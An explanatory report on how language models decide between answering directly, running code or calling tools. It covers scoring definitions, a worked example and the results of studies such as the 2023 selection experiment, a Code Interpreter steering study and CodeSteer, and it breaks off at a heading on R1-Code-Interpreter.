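# How reliably language models choose between tools, code and direct answers

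## What a routing decision is and how it can be scored

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. By itself it can only write, so developers connect it to tools such as a calculator, a web search engine, a Python interpreter or a company's customer database. An agent is a model that works through tasks using such tools.

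An agent can handle a request by answering from what the model learned in training, running code, searching the web, calling a more specialised tool, asking the user for a missing detail, or passing the request to another model. Each of these options is a route, and whatever chooses between them is a router. The model can err by not using a tool when it needs one, or by using one when it doesn't. If a user wants today's exchange rate and the model answers from memory, the answer can only be a guess. Searching the web for the capital of France takes time and money for a question the model could have answered from memory, and may return a misleading page.

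### How a tool call works

In a tool call, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it, the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model writes a structured request, and ordinary software, rather than the model, carries it out.

For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts these definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. The prompt does not include the tool's code. According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for openly available models, the model has only the function's name, arguments and description to go on. It therefore chooses a tool based on what someone wrote about it, which may not match how the tool behaves.

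The model then generates text, which Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows in raw form. In its example, the prompt declares one function, which returns the current temperature at a given place, and the user asks about London. The model outputs one short line between special markers, containing the function's name and the argument "London". The developer's software has to detect that line, extract the name and argument, run the function and append the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and writes an ordinary sentence that includes the temperature. It could also write another call, and the cycle would repeat until it gives a plain answer.

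An answer and a tool call are two possible continuations of the same prompt, and the model generates either one token by token, with no separate switch between them. When the model that will answer also makes this choice, the arrangement is called self-routing, and anything that influences text generation can influence the route. For example, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that Claude by default determines on each turn whether to call a tool or reply, and that one line in the system prompt can make calls more or less frequent. Developers can also override the choice with a setting that forbids calls or, on some models, forces one.

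### Who chooses, and when

A developer who does not trust self-routing can put a separate router in front of the model. This router, which may be a second language model or a small classifier, chooses a route before any answer is generated. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls this pre-generation routing. The router can use only the request and any information it has about the options, such as their prices or specialities.

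The opposite approach is to try each method before choosing between them. In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (2023), a model solves a problem once in written steps and once as a program. If the two answers differ, the model gets a further prompt to choose which attempt to trust. This gives the router far more evidence, but the developer pays for both attempts and saves nothing on tools. It also works only for attempts that can be discarded, which rules out actions such as sending an email.

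### Need, benefit and the scores to beat

The same definitions apply to all these arrangements. For a request $x$, a given model and a given tool, $s_0(x)$ is the score when the model answers without the tool, and $s_1(x)$ is the score when it has to use the tool. Both scores range from 0 to 1. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive two quantities from these scores in *To Call or Not to Call* and measure them on seven models.

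- **Tool need.** The request needs the tool if $s_0(x) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the request needs the tool if the model gets it wrong alone.
- **Tool benefit.** $B(x) = s_1(x) - s_0(x)$.

Need depends on the model and the request. Benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it, so it is harder to predict. The two are linked because benefit can never exceed $1 - s_0(x)$, so a model that already answers perfectly cannot gain from using a tool. It can still do worse, since a search may return a bad page that leads it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Need does not guarantee benefit either, because the search may find nothing useful or the model may enter the wrong calculation into the calculator.

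Write $\pi(x) = 1$ if the router calls the tool and $\pi(x) = 0$ if it does not. Overuse is a call on a request that does not need the tool. Underuse is the absence of a call on a request that does. Over $n$ requests the router's score is

$$S(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[s_0(x) + \pi(x)\,B(x)\big].$$

Two fixed policies ignore the request. "Never call" scores the average of $s_0$ and "always call" scores the average of $s_1$. The gap between them is the average benefit, and a router should at least beat the better of the two. The hindsight best takes whichever route turned out better on each request, so it scores the average of $\max(s_0(x), s_1(x))$. Wu and colleagues stress that this is an upper bound and not a usable method, because it requires both outcomes in advance. If calls cost money, the hindsight rule calls only where the benefit exceeds the price. If at most $K$ calls are allowed,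 it calls on the requests with the $K$ largest positive benefits.

The gap between the two yardsticks can be large, as it is in the related problem of choosing which of several models should answer. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for choosing the best model for each question in hindsight. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight reaches only 73.1. Most of the apparent opportunity therefore lies in differences between individual questions, which routers have had little success in exploiting. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison across 21 datasets and 33 models, likewise found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

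### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how the definitions relate to each other. A model with a search tool answers 100 factual questions twice, once without searching and once with a compulsory search, and the questions fall into four groups. The last column gives the number of searches made by a router that has to choose whether to search.

| Outcome | Questions | Needs the tool? | Benefit | Router searches on |
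|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 62 | No | 0 | 30 |
| Right only without the tool | 8 | No | −1 | 4 |
| Right only with the tool | 18 | Yes | +1 | 12 |
| Wrong either way | 12 | Yes | 0 | 6 |

A model that never searches gets 70 questions right, made up of 62 that it gets right on either route and 8 that it gets right only without searching. If it always searches, it gets 80 right, which are the same 62 plus 18 that it gets right only by searching. Choosing the better route for each question in hindsight would get 88 right (62 + 8 + 18), because the model gets the other 12 wrong on either route.

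The router gets all 62 questions in the first row, where the route makes no difference. It also gets 4 of the 8 that require not searching and 12 of the 18 that require searching, for a total of 78. That is two points below always searching, regardless of the question. The router still did better than chance, since distributing its 52 searches at random would have scored about 75 on average. It also made roughly half as many searches as the rule that beat it, so it would be the better choice if the price per search were high enough.

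Thirty questions need the tool because the model fails them alone, but the tool corrects the answer on only 18 of them. Measured against need, the router overuses the tool 34 times (30 + 4) and underuses it 12 times (6 + 6), so 46 of its 100 decisions are mismatches. Only ten of these lost a point. Four were searches that spoiled a right answer, and six were missing searches that would have produced one. The other 36 changed no answer. Thirty were redundant searches, and six were skipped searches on questions the model would have failed even with the tool, so those six are hard to count as mistakes.

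Need is still worth predicting, because with right-or-wrong scoring, a router that called the tool exactly when the model needed help would match the best score possible in hindsight. Here it would search on 30 questions and score 88, with 12 of the searches wasted. Need is also easier to predict than benefit, and on this kind of task, predicting it well would be enough to reach that best score.

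Final accuracy shows almost none of this. A second router that searched on 8 of the 18 questions in the third row and nowhere else would score 62 + 8 + 8 = 78. A third that searched on everything except 2 of those 18 would score 62 + 16 = 78. All three routers have the same accuracy, but they make 52, 8 and 98 searches respectively. The second should search more and the third should search less, but a developer who saw only their accuracy could not tell them apart.

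### Establishing which route was correct

The table covers questions that somebody has already sorted. Sorting real requests is the hard part, and researchers do it in three ways: they label each request in advance, run it with and without the tool, or have a grader read the record afterwards.

Scoring against fixed labels takes the least effort. For the 3,652-question test in *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) used a language model to select questions that depend on live data, a database or some other specialised resource, so a direct answer would always be made up. They left some questions unchanged, and for these a tool call is correct. They removed a detail the tool requires from others, so the model being tested should ask for it. ASLast group asks for something related that the available tool cannot supply, and the model should say so. These labels can cover routes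 that the formulas above leave out, such as asking the user a question, which produces no final answer to score.

Whether a question needs a tool depends partly on the model, so a fixed label for each question can be wrong for some models. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave small models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator, and counted a problem as needing the tool for a model if that model failed it even once. By that test, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on about 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 52%, so no single set of labels fits both. The objection is much weaker for questions such as tomorrow's weather, which no model can have learned in training.

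Running the request avoids the problem. A run without the tool shows whether the model needs it, and adding a run with the tool shows whether it helps. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such runs with tasks designed to test the need for a tool. The tasks involve sums that may be too large, facts that the model may not know, or procedures that may be too long to trace without mistakes, and each type has easy, medium and hard versions. The hard factual tasks ask about invented people and events, which cannot occur in any training data. The researchers made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed.

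Models do not always give the same answer, so a label from one run depends partly on luck. The strict rule of Cheng and colleagues guards against lucky successes by requiring ten right answers in a row. But a model that is right nine times in ten has only about a 35% chance of achieving this, so the rule will usually label it as needing help. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much a wrong answer matters.

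Luck also inflates the hindsight best, a problem that *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) raises for routing among models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time with the tool and half the time without it. If it is run once each way, at least one answer will be right three times in four, so the hindsight best averages 0.75, while no router could expect more than 0.5. The tool's measured benefit will be +1 a quarter of the time and −1 another quarter, although its true benefit is zero. Some of the gap between routers and the hindsight best is therefore noise, and measuring how much requires repeated runs.

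"Without the tool" can mean that the tool was absent or that it was available and the model didn't use it. The formula for $S(\pi)$ treats these cases as the same, but they may not be. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help, such as an astronomical data lookup for a question about which planet is closest to the Sun. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on fewer than one question in twelve. When asked to name an instrument it had identified correctly before, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only whether the model avoided the useless tool would have rated it highly. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were barely affected, so the effect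 should be checked for each model rather than corrected by a fixed amount.

In a comparison between runs that forbid tool calls and runs that force them, forbidding calls may not be equivalent to removing the tools, because Anthropic's price tables still count a tool-use prompt when calls are forbidden but the developer supplies a tool. Forcing calls is not always possible either. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists recent models that reject forced calls, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. To test these models, a researcher has to ask for the call in the prompt and then check that it happened. On models that accept forced calls, forcing one skips the reasoning the model might otherwise write first.

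Finally, a grader is a language model that reads the record of a finished run and judges whether the route was sensible. It needs no reference answer or second run, so it is practical for real traffic, where nobody knows the right answer and some actions cannot be repeated. Graders make errors, and Ross and colleagues caution that scores can change with the choice of grader. The record of one run also doesn't show whether the answer would have been right without a search, so even a careful grader has to estimate this. In the 100-question example, the router made 52 searches, and 42 of them ended in a right answer. Only 12 of those answers depended on the search, and the other 30 would have been right without it.

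## Comparing a written solution with a program: the 2023 selection experiment

*Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* reports James Zhao and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the earlier example of a model that tries both methods before choosing one.

The first attempt used chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences and does the arithmetic itself. The second used PAL (program-aided language model), in which the model writes a short Python function and an interpreter runs it and returns the answer. The model has to understand the question and plan the solution either way, but with PAL the interpreter does the arithmetic.

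When the answers differed, the same model chose between them, given the question and both solutions as options A and B. The prompt began with worked examples, which the researchers made by planting an error in one of two solutions. For the three OpenAI models they tested, the prompt showed the program but not the number it produced, so the model had to judge the code by reading it.

The selector also wrote a short explanation, but only after choosing, so the explanation is weak evidence of why it chose. In one question, someone had overstated a concert's audience by 20% and reported 48 people. The program correctly divided 48 by 1.2, while the written solution subtracted 20% from 48. ChatGPT chose the program, but the reason it gave was that the written solution had rounded its answer.

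### Where prose and programs go wrong

To see how the methods differ, Zhao and colleagues read 100 cases where ChatGPT's written solution and its program gave different answers to a school-level word problem from the GSM8K dataset. They chose 50 where only the written solution was right and 50 where only the program was right, so the sample shows what kinds of error each method makes but not which method fails more often.

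Written solutions failed more often on calculation and on keeping track of quantities. ChatGPT was asked how much more it costs to repave a 490-metre street than a 150-metre one at $194 a metre. In prose, it set the problem up correctly but multiplied wrongly, and its answer was off by $200. In another case, it had to work out the cost of one $5 pack of cloths for each of eight clients. It multiplied eight by five to get 40 packs, then charged $5 for each pack.

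Programs failed more often because the question was misread, and on problems that require working backwards. In one question, two pairs of heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. The program calculated the price of the boots by subtracting five dollars from the price of the heels instead of adding five. Another question said that Seth is twice as old as Brooke and that their ages will add up to 28 in two years. In prose, ChatGPT called Brooke's age $x$, solved the equation and found that Seth is 16. The program used a fixed gap of four years for "twice as old" and returned 14. The interpreter ran both programs without error, but exact arithmetic can't correct a calculation that the model has set up wrongly.

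### What selection gained

Selection was more accurate than either method alone on GSM8K for all three models. The last column of the table covers only questions where exactly one attempt was right, because the choice doesn't affect the result on the others.

| Model | Prose | Program | Selection | Hindsight best | Selector chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 74.8% |
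| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 72.6% |

The gains were modest. ChatGPT's selector gained 1.8 of the 8.6 points available over prose alone. The study used eight datasets, seven of arithmetic and one of date puzzles. Selection beat the better method in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, tied with it in three and did slightly worse in two.

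Zhao and colleagues ran the selector on GSM8K with the options in both orders, and the table reports the better result for each model. The other order lowered accuracy by a point or less for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but order affected Codex much more. Codex picked the prose solution 71.9% of the time when it came first and 17.3% when it came second. With prose first, its accuracy fell to 69.9%, which is worse than running the program every time.

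### When a selector helps

When the prose solution was listed first, Codex still chose correctly 56.7% of the time, which is better than chance, yet it lost accuracy. Proposition 1 in the paper explains how this can happen.

Call the method with the better overall record method 1 and the other method 2. For a question $x$, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be their chances of answering correctly. The difference is

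$$R(x) = p_2(x) - p_1(x),$$

which is positive where method 2 is better and negative where method 1 is better. If method 2 is the one that uses a tool, $R(x)$ is the tool benefit defined earlier.

Suppose the selector picks method 2 with probability $q(x)$. Its chance of a right answer is then

$$(1-q(x))\,p_1(x) + q(x)\,p_2(x) = p_1(x) + q(x)R(x).$$

Averaged over all questions, the selector therefore improves on method 1 by the average of $q(x)R(x)$.

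The remaining step is to replace $q(x)$ with a measure of how good the selector is. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the selector picks the better method for question $x$.

- Where $R(x) \geq 0$, the better choice is method 2, so $q(x) = \rho(x)$ and the contribution is $|R(x)|\rho(x)$.
- Where $R(x) < 0$, the better choice is method 1, so $q(x) = 1-\rho(x)$ and the contribution is $-|R(x)|(1-\rho(x))$, or equivalently $|R(x)|(\rho(x)-1)$.

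Write $\mathbb{1}\{R(x)<0\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when $R(x)$ is negative and 0 otherwise. This puts both cases into one formula:

$$\mathrm{err} = \mathrm{err}_1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|R(x)|\,(\rho(x) - \mathbb{1}\{R(x)<0\})\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the selector's error rate, $\mathrm{err}_1$ is method 1's error rate, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. Where method 1 is better, the selector can at best match it, so any improvement must come from questions where method 2 is better.

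Take two equally common types of question. Method 1 succeeds on 90% of the first type and 60% of the second, so its error rate is 25%. Method 2 succeeds on 50% and 90%, for an error rate of 30%. The differences $R$ are −0.4 and +0.3. If the selector picks the better method 80% of the time on both types, the improvement is

$$\tfrac12\big[0.4(0.8-1) + 0.3(0.8)\big] = 0.08,$$

and the error rate falls from 25% to 17%. A coin flip gives $\tfrac12[0.4(-0.5)+0.3(0.5)] = -0.025$, which raises it to 27.5%. The selector breaks even when $0.7\rho = 0.4$, or at about 57%. It has to beat a coin flip because the alternative is to use method 1 every time, and method 1 is the better bet before anyone looks at the question.

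The same calculation works for the GSM8K results. The models answered with randomness turned off, so each attempt was either right or wrong and $R$ was always −1, 0 or 1. The break-even rate is therefore the stronger method's share of the questions that only one method got right. Based on the published accuracies, it is about 63% for Codex, 54% for ChatGPT and 55% for GPT-4. Of Codex's two rates, 74.8% is above break-even and 56.7% is below it.

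By the formula, it also helps to pair methods that fail on different questions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT choose between two prose solutions, one generated with a little randomness. Perfect selection would have gained 7.5 points, nearly as much as when choosing between prose and code. ChatGPT chose correctly 52.2% of the time, which produced no gain. Models seem to have difficulty choosing between similar solutions, even when one is wrong.

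### A selector that is usually wrong

Theorem 1 shows that, for some set of questions and some pair of methods, a selector can lower the error rate even if its chance of picking the better method is arbitrarily small.

This works because the average of $\rho(x)$ counts every question equally, while the error formula weights each one by $|R(x)|$. If method 1 is better by 45 percentage points on ten of 100 questions, and method 2 is better by 5 points on the other 90, the methods tie overall. A selector that chooses correctly on all ten but on only nine of the 90 picks the better method 19% of the time. It still beats either method used alone by 0.45 points, because each of its mistakes loses only 5 points.

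The theorem shows only that such cases exist. The paper presents ChatGPT's result on the date puzzles as a real example, since a success rate of 53.6% brought a gain of 1.1 points. But that rate covers questions where one attempt was right and the other wrong, so every mistake lowered the score by the same amount, and the selector needed about 52% to break even. It did slightly better than that, which is a less surprising result than the theorem describes.

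### Judging finished attempts

Finished attempts gave the selector concrete evidence, such as a subtraction that should have been an addition. ChatGPT had no such evidence when it had to choose code before any attempt existed.

Proposition 1 assumes that the choice depends on the question, not on how a particular attempt turned out. In the earlier example of two routes that are each right half the time, no choice made in advance can beat 50%, but a judge that reads both attempts and always recognises a right one would reach the hindsight best of 75%. High accuracy in the selection experiment would therefore be weak evidence that the same model could have picked the route beforehand.

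Although their method makes both attempts at each question, Zhao and colleagues presented it as cheaper than self-consistency, in which a model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. Running their procedure five times per question with ChatGPT scored 88.2% on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and cost $29. Voting over 80 prose attempts reached the same score for $180. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) objected that five runs still require 10 to 15 model calls per question, with no way to stop early on easy ones.

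### What later work found

The accuracies are now out of date. The researchers ran these OpenAI models between February and June 2023, and GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K already left little room for improvement. The question of how well a model can choose among finished attempts is still relevant.

Saparkhan and colleagues found that a judge is often unnecessary. They alternated prose and program attempts and stopped as soon as one of each agreed. Across five models and five sets of problems, the first two attempts agreed on 78.6% of questions. The procedure averaged 4.3 attempts and scored 85.4%, against 84.6% for a vote over 40 prose attempts. Stopping when two prose attempts agreed was less accurate, which is consistent with the earlier finding about similar methods. A selector used only for disagreements can't correct cases where prose and code agree on a wrong answer. In those cases, both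 attempts usually relied on the same misreading of the question, such as treating a recurring pay rise as a single one.

For questions that do need a judge, comparing attempts works better than grading them one at a time. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model QwQ-32B produce 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. Majority voting scored 68.4%, having the model grade each solution separately scored 69.1%, and having it compare up to 16 at once scored 72.1%. Choosing the best solution in hindsight would have scored 85.2%, so comparison closed only a small part of the gap above majority voting.

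How the judge is asked also matters. To deal with the order problem, Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, showed each pair of solutions in both orders and kept a preference only if it was the same both times. They also replaced the general question of which solution is better with five narrower ones, such as whether the logic is sound. On GPT-5.2's solutions to problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, this method scored 39.8%, compared with 31.2% for asking the general question five times. Across all their tests, the majority of judges preferred the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of pairs with one right and one wrong. These rates are higher than the 60% to 75% from 2023, but the problems and solution pairs were different, so better judging may explain only part of the rise.

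Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, distinguished mistakes that vary from one judgment to the next from those that recur every time. Repeating the judgments averages out only the first kind. When Gemini-3.1-Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, accuracy levelled off about nine points below what the best choices in hindsight would have achieved, however many times the model judged the attempts.

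One likely cause of these recurring mistakes is that the same model solves the problem and judges the solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models checking answers one at a time. They found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Judges were also more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gave results consistent with this. GPT-4 chose correctly between ChatGPT's prose and Codex's programs 84.8% of the time, while ChatGPT did so 70.6% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so its higher accuracy could be due to its ability, its independence from the solver, or both.

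Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where recognising a right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. School arithmetic was therefore a favourable test for a method that judges finished attempts.

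## When ChatGPT chose between running code and reasoning in text

Attempting every question twice takes a lot of extra computation, so most products have the model choose a method before it starts. In ChatGPT, the model could write Python programs and run them with a tool called Code Interpreter at any point in an answer, or it could work everything out in text.

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's models chose between running code and reasoning in text, and whether other methods did better. It used 14 tasks that a program can in principle solve. Five were mathematical, four were logic puzzles in ordinary language, and the others involved planning for robots, stacking blocks or counting the letters in a word. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3 Sonnet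 and Mixtral 8x7B. Only the first three had Code Interpreter, and o1-preview attempted only five tasks. All six models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because, for most tasks, the researchers recorded whether each answer used code or text as well as whether it was right.

### Errors on medium-sized multiplications

The difficulty of multiplication can be measured by the number of digits. With Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and wrote programs for very large ones, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too large for it to multiply correctly in text but not large enough to make it write code.

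Out of every 100 multiplication questions, GPT-4o used code for 77 and got them all right. It answered the other 23 in text and got 16 wrong. When told to use code every time, it scored 100%, so all 16 errors came from underusing code. It probably overused code as well. GPT-4o scored 38% when restricted to text, which suggests that it could have answered roughly 30 of the 77 without code. Using code for those questions took extra time but didn't reduce accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were worse at multiplying in text, but both scored 100% with Code Interpreter because they used code for every question.

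### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player is given numbers, usually four, and must combine them with arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. A short program can try every combination. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved under four conditions.

| Model | Told to use text | Told to use code | Code Interpreter, free choice | Code Interpreter, told to use code |
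|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 12 | 92 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 9 | 62 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 5 | 18 | 63 |

When free to choose, GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text and solved 18%, while GPT-3.5 always used code and solved 92%. In further tests, GPT-4o switched to code only when the puzzles became extremely complex. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models being more confident in their own reasoning.

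GPT-4o-mini also used code every time, but it solved far fewer puzzles than GPT-3.5. In the paper's example, with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operations to reach 24. GPT-4o-mini guessed that (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 = 24 and wrote a program to evaluate that one expression, which equals 25. Its next guess was (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which equals 13. A search would have found 12 × (6 − 4) × 1. Counting tool calls would not distinguish the two models, although GPT-4o-mini's programs only checked guesses it had already made in text.

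Telling the models to write code did not reliably fix this. When the researchers added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question", the models wrote code, but often the wrong kind of program. A model could still reason in text first and put only the result into code. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6, for example, GPT-3.5 first stated in text that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) makes 24, then wrote a program to calculate that expression, which equals 5.

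Longer instructions had effects that were just as unpredictable. A prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, includes instructions on when to use code and to check the results. Adding it to the question raised GPT-4o's score on the Game of 24 to 88%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 13% on the Game of 24 and 1% on multiplication.

### Comparing the methods across tasks

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a plain average would give the hard ones little influence. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each score by the best score on that task. For method $j$, the average normalised score is

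$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{ij}}{\max_k s_{ik}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the method's success rate on task $i$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the maximum is over all the methods tried with the same model. GPT-4o's best result on the Game of 24 was 88%, so its 18% with Code Interpreter counts as about 20. A normalised score of 80 therefore does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. It also cannot show which of two models is better, because each model has its own maximum.

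The next table shows averages across models for the seven existing methods, then for three that the researchers proposed. Token counts include the prompt and the answer.

| Method | Normalised score | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 72.8 | 575 | 7.6 |
| Told to use text | 73.9 | 1,016 | 11.7 |
| Told to use code | 77.2 | 683 | 10.3 |
| Told to reason first, then write code | 77.1 | 916 | 9.0 |
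| AutoGen prompt added to the question | 74.8 | 1,191 | 11.5 |
| AutoGen prompt as system prompt | 67.7 | 581 | 8.0 |
| Code Interpreter | 76.3 | 1,045 | 19.3 |
| *Proposed:* Code Interpreter, told to use code | 74.5 | 1,422 | 24.3 |
| *Proposed:* text and code answers, then a summary | 79.5 | 3,680 | 17.4 |
| *Proposed:* model rates its confidence in each route | 69.4 | 1,408 | 10.0 |

The Code Interpreter averages cover only the three GPT models. Always using code averaged 75.3 on those models, so letting the model choose scored about one point higher and took nearly twice as long.

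No method was best on every task. GPT-4o scored 79.9 when it always used text and 80.3 when it always used code, but code was better for counting letters (100% against 71%) and text was better for questions about dates (88% against 64%). Picking the better of the two for each task in hindsight would have raised the score to about 90.

Code did worse than text reasoning on some tasks because the program was hard to write. In one task, lifters with different strengths have to move a pile of boxes in as few steps as possible, and GPT-4o's program got stuck in an infinite loop. In other cases, the model translated the question into code incorrectly. One question said that Jane left her job on 20 March 2020 and that 176 days had passed, then asked for the date a year before "today". In text, GPT-4o correctly answered 12 September 2019. Its program took the date from the computer's clock, subtracted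 a year and ignored the 176 days.

### Three remedies without training

The simplest proposal was to keep Code Interpreter and tell the model to use code. This raised GPT-4o's normalised score from 83.5 to 85.7 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 64.5 to 58.5, largely because GPT-3.5 stopped writing programs that searched.

The second proposal resembles the 2023 selection experiment, except that after reading both attempts the model writes its own final answer, which can differ from either. This method had the best average score, 2.3 points above always using code, but it used more than five times as many tokens. The model achieved much of that gain with about a third of the second proposal's tokens, scoring 78.6, when it always used code and could revise its program once after seeing the output. Revision lowered the scores of methods that mostly produced text, probably because they gave the model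 no program output to learn from.

*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later took the same idea further by running several agents in parallel, each with a different way of using code and search. On Gemini 2.5 models, this improved average accuracy by up to 3.55% over the best alternative with nearly the same compute. The alternatives also made many attempts, so the result is not evidence that running every method is a better use of compute than choosing the right one.

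The last proposal directly tests whether a model can choose in advance. The model gives two ratings from 0 to 10, one for its confidence in solving the problem with code and one for text, then uses the method with the higher score. If the scores are close, the prompt tells it to start with text. GPT-4o did fairly well, with a normalised score of 86.9, but GPT-3.5 scored 59.2 and Mixtral 49.0.

These ratings also cast doubt on the explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote more code because it was less confident. When Chen and colleagues asked both models to rate the two routes, GPT-3.5 chose text for 85% of the multiplications and got most of them wrong, although it had used code for all of them with Code Interpreter. GPT-4o chose code for 81%. The models may differ more because of how OpenAI trained each one to use the tool than because of how they rate their own abilities, but the experiment cannot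 settle this.

### CodeSteer: a second model gives directions

Yongchao Chen, the first author of the 2024 study, went on to lead two projects that trained the choice instead of prompting for it. The first was a system that Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, built around a small second model. This guide, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, directs GPT-4o but does not solve the problem itself. It works in rounds:

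1. The guide reads the question, chooses code or text, and writes an instruction for GPT-4o.
2. GPT-4o writes a complete answer. If the answer contains a program, the system runs it.
3. A simple script looks for loops, searches and calculations in the program and warns the guide if it seems too simple. This is meant to catch programs that only restate a guess. GPT-4o also writes a separate program to test its answer against the conditions in the question.
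4. The guide reads the results and either accepts the answer or sends a new instruction, which may change the route. The system stops after five rounds at most.

To train the guide, the researchers first had GPT-4o play both roles and kept about 12,000 conversations that ended in a right answer. The guide learned to imitate these. A conversation that started with text, failed and switched to code could still end in a right answer, so imitation alone could teach the guide to start with text. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the last two rounds double weight.

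They then trained the guide on about 5,500 pairs of alternative instructions, one better than the other. A conversation that ends in round $i$ scores $15-i$ if the answer is right and $-i$ if it is wrong. An earlier instruction receives the average score of the continuations that the researchers sampled from it. Suppose two continuations of "use code" end in round 2, one with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. The instruction scores $(13-2)/2 = 5.5$. If both continuations of "use text" end with wrong answers in round 3, that instruction scores −3, and the guide learns to prefer code for this question. The researchers excluded pairs in which neither score was positive. Otherwise training would have rewarded the guide for giving up early, because a wrong answer in round 2 scores higher than one in round 5.

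The test had 37 tasks with 100 questions each. The guide's training included other questions from 28 of the tasks and none from the remaining nine. In this study the normalised score uses the best result from any system, so it does allow comparisons between models.

| System | 28 seen tasks | 9 unseen tasks | All tasks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 59.3 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 566 |
| GPT-4o, reasons and then writes code | 71.6 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 950 |
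| GPT-4o, trained model picks the route once | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 587 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 4,693 |
| o1, text reasoning | 83.8 | 79.4 | 82.7 | not available |

Without the normalisation, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from about 47% to 75%, against 72% for o1.

The third row of the table shows the effect of the routing decision alone. A small model of the same kind, trained on the same amount of data, chose code or text once and gave GPT-4o no further guidance. This scored 8.3 points higher than always writing code. CodeSteer's reviews and further attempts added 8.5 points but used eight times as many tokens, not counting the guide's own. Removing the test program lowered CodeSteer's score to 75.0, and removing the script that looks for overly simple programs lowered it to 77.3. About half of CodeSteer's advantage over always using code therefore seems to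 depend on examining finished work, which is easier than choosing in advance.

CodeSteer's results on unseen tasks were uneven. It raised success at placing queens on a chessboard from 8% to 78%. It also raised success at multiplication from 11% to 95%, although always using code would have scored 100%. On a puzzle about deducing a lock's combination from earlier guesses, it scored only 24%, while o1 scored 60% by reasoning in text. On a puzzle about taking machines apart according to a list of rules, it scored 56% and o1 scored 96%. The unseen tasks came from the same two collections as the training tasks, so they are a fairly easy test of whether the guide generalises.

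The guide was trained only with GPT-4o, but it also helped other models on most tasks in a smaller set of five. However, it lowered Mistral Large's success rate on the queens puzzle from 60% to 41% and GPT-3.5's on a card game from 25% to 9%.

### R1-Code-Interpreter: one model learns to decide

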